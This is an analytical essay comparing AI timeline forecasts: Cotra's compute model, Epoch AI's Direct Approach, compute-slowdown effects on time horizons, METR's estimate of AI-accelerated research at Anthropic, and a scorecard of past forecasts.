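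Cotra had based the efficiency estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that efficiency at image recognition doubled every 16 months. The forecast assumed a slower doubling, about every 32 months, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like ImageNet, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. That was sensible, but matching a 2012 image network was an easy target with few gains left, and efficiency has improved much faster at the frontier. Cotra had also written that this estimate had less research behind it than any other input.

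Critics mostly attacked the anchors, which matter much less than the growth rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the result barely changes if only the most plausible anchor is kept, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead. The model had about twelve orders of magnitude to cross, which takes 22 years at 3.6× a year and 12 years at 10.7×. Getting the threshold wrong by two orders of magnitude would move those dates by about four years and two years. Slower growth therefore makes the forecast date later and more sensitive to errors in the threshold.

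Cotra's forecast was too late because inputs grew faster than she expected. The ceilings on spending and hardware can't explain the error, because developers are still far below them. The spending ceiling, one percent of American output, is about $300 billion, while Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on all its computing.

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, which adds AI's help with research, the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. This shows how much one weakly supported number can matter. It doesn't confirm the threshold, since nobody has reached it, and the "actual" efficiency growth is one of several estimates. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical median, partly because it used fixed values for uncertain growth rates.

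### How ceilings create a long tail

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, published in 2023, draws its growth rates and most of its limits from probability distributions. It also bases its estimate of training compute on a scaling law for language models instead of on the brain. The better a model predicts text, the more of its output a judge has to read to tell it apart from a human expert's. If the judge has to read roughly a scientific paper's worth, the model can probably do scientific work. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to train such a model.

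This is an upper bound, since developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating people. Epoch AI therefore moved each estimate two sevenths of the way to 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30.

The model includes these limits on the inputs:

| Input | Median limit | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency | 5.2 orders of magnitude | 2.2–12 |
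| Spending on one training run | 0.14% of world output | 0.014–1.5% |
| Gains from specialised chip design | 250× | Fixed |

For spending and algorithms, it applies the limit with the formula

κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v/l))

Here v is the value that unlimited growth would give and l is the limit. When v is a tenth of the limit, the formula lowers it by only 5%. When v equals the limit, the result is 63% of the limit, and further growth in v adds less and less. As on a logistic curve, nearly all the slowing happens within the last factor of ten below the limit.

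The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. The probability was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, then rose only six percentage points, to 91%, by 2100.

That long tail comes from the ceilings. Without limits, at the mid-range growth rates in Epoch AI's printed specification, spending and algorithms alone would add about 0.58 orders of magnitude a year, or 35 by 2084. Almost any requirement would be met long before then. In the late simulations, the inputs must have reached their limits before meeting the requirement, then grown slowly with the world economy. A ceiling hardly changes the date if it is above the requirement, but can delay it by decades if it is below. Ceilings can therefore greatly change the chance of a very long wait while leaving the median much the same.

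Epoch AI said the results did not represent its overall view and that models of this type can overstate the chance of very long timelines. This model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research as it approaches the threshold.

### Time horizons if compute slows

The most direct published estimate of what a compute slowdown would do comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A, and research on algorithms depends on experimental compute E:

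Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute.

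If developers divide compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to total research compute. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so in this model their growth rates are proportional, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. This is the pessimistic case in the opening arithmetic, where efficiency slowed along with compute.

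The researchers checked part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose developers used the same methods at different sizes. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers acknowledge that two families are little evidence.

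They then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected arrival of a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability it came seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because models reach the easier ones before growth slows. If the flattening in the two families is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

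Progress has since been faster than even their forecast without a slowdown. If the horizon is now a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, a working month is two doublings away and would arrive in mid-2027. This doesn't refute the conditional forecast, since the slowdown it describes hasn't started. But the model assumes that AI labour can't speed up research without more chips. Adding human researchers changes little, because halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, but adding automated researchers could change much more.

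### Automation pulls the other way

The strongest evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

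METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, applies to well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3× or 3×. The estimate drops to 1.4× when METR includes models from developers other than Anthropic. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. One of Epoch AI's four measures of AI progress showed no acceleration.

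Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up its competitors.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress doubled, AI would be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress. If the total doubles from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the pace without more experimental compute takes nine times (3²) the labour.

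Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12×. If that speed-up feeds back into still better AI, simply extending the trend would produce superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

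Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the calculation's assumption that experimental compute stays on its old trend. A company whose researchers produce far more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the pace through labour alone takes 7.4 times as much labour, but tripling both labour and experimental compute has the same effect. By this reasoning, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

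This is compatible with METR's finding that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, because experiments use other chips. It matters for timelines because if part of the speed-up came from buying more chips for research, a ceiling on compute would remove that part.

#### Which effect is larger?

An automation speed-up and a compute slowdown can cancel out. The table returns to the system that takes three more orders of magnitude of effective compute and gives the years until it arrives:

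| Compute growth per year | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1.5× | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| None | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

If algorithms improve twice as fast, compute growth can fall from 4× to 1.5× and the system still arrives slightly earlier than in the original scenario. The lower rows are optimistic, though, because in them research speeds up even when researchers get few or no additional chips. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, experimental compute is the only bottleneck, so the scenarios in the two columns on the right couldn't happen without faster compute growth. The disagreement about which effect will be larger is therefore mostly about how far AI labour can replace experiments, a question on which the takeoff models also differ.

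The AI Futures Project now expects automation to speed up AI progress more than slower growth in inputs holds it back. In February, its forecasters still gave the slowdown a lot of weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their scenario of a takeoff in 2027. They expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would delay progress further before any speedup from automation.

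In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. This was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given it a chance of under 4%. They then estimated in several ways when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers:

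| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's 1.7× | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

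The forecasters expect this AI in 2027 and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Some of these methods don't require progress to accelerate further. For example, extrapolating the recent pace of improvement in research taste gives 2027 even without more help from automation. A compute slowdown in 2028 would come too late to matter for that forecast, just as the late slowdown in the opening example caused a delay of only half a year.

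But the methods are less independent than they seem, since they rely heavily on about a year of evidence from one company. The earliest date is also the least convincing, because the forecasters got it by keeping only simulations that were very unlikely under their own model. The date therefore depends on the model's behaviour in the very situation it had failed to predict. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

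Not everyone has moved their timelines as far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date a lot, and past measurements are noisy.

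### Minutes instead of hours

Naam objects that forecasters are extrapolating the wrong measurements. For the AI frontier at the start of September, extending METR's trend with capability scores gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam estimates that the horizon on companies' real research tasks is much shorter, at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one, though these ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares estimates for the same models.

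Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can score, so we should expect some gap. Naam credits METR with recognising this and trying to build better tests. METR's acceleration estimate has the same weakness because, as Lorica points out, much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work delays a forecast by a limited amount. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about three years if they double every seven months. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam found it did between June and October, the delay has no obvious limit.

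Part of the gap may come from impossible tasks, one of the objections that Naam discusses. Suppose no one can do 15% of the tasks that employees give to an AI. To succeed at 80% overall, the AI then has to succeed at 94% of the rest. On METR's success curve, if a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the impossible tasks would shorten the measured 80% horizon by another factor of five. That would still leave an almost sevenfold difference out of a 33-fold gap.

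Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam had to leave the company out because it hasn't published comparable data. The case for imminent automation therefore relies mainly on evidence from Anthropic, while the case against it relies mainly on evidence from OpenAI and Google. Comparable task records from all three companies would do more to settle the disagreement than another extrapolation of benchmark scores.

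### Eighteen months of underestimates

Forecasters who expected slower progress have done badly so far. These are some of the predictions that Todd scored in October:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
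| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most other forecasters on both tests. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

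A few forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months generally took six to 18. Progress has run at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so that scenario is still one of the most accurate forecasts.

This record is good evidence against assuming by default that AI progress will disappoint, and against any plateau that should be visible by now, such as the one implied by Ge and colleagues' single logistic. But it contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and that many of his forecasts split the difference between it and the slower earlier trend. When the faster trend continued, those forecasts were all wrong for the same reason.

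Past underestimates do not show that today's forecasts are still too slow. Todd corrected his approach at the end of 2025 and did better afterwards, and the AI Futures Project has just moved its dates much earlier. A forecaster who corrects again for past errors may be counting the same evidence twice.

Forecasters' record of expecting too little growth is very weak evidence about whether a plateau will come in 2029 or 2032. Far below a ceiling, growth is almost as fast as it would be without one, so their forecasts would have been wrong by almost the same amount either way. If effective compute grows twice as fast as expected, it reaches both the threshold and a fixed ceiling in about half the time, but the order stays the same.
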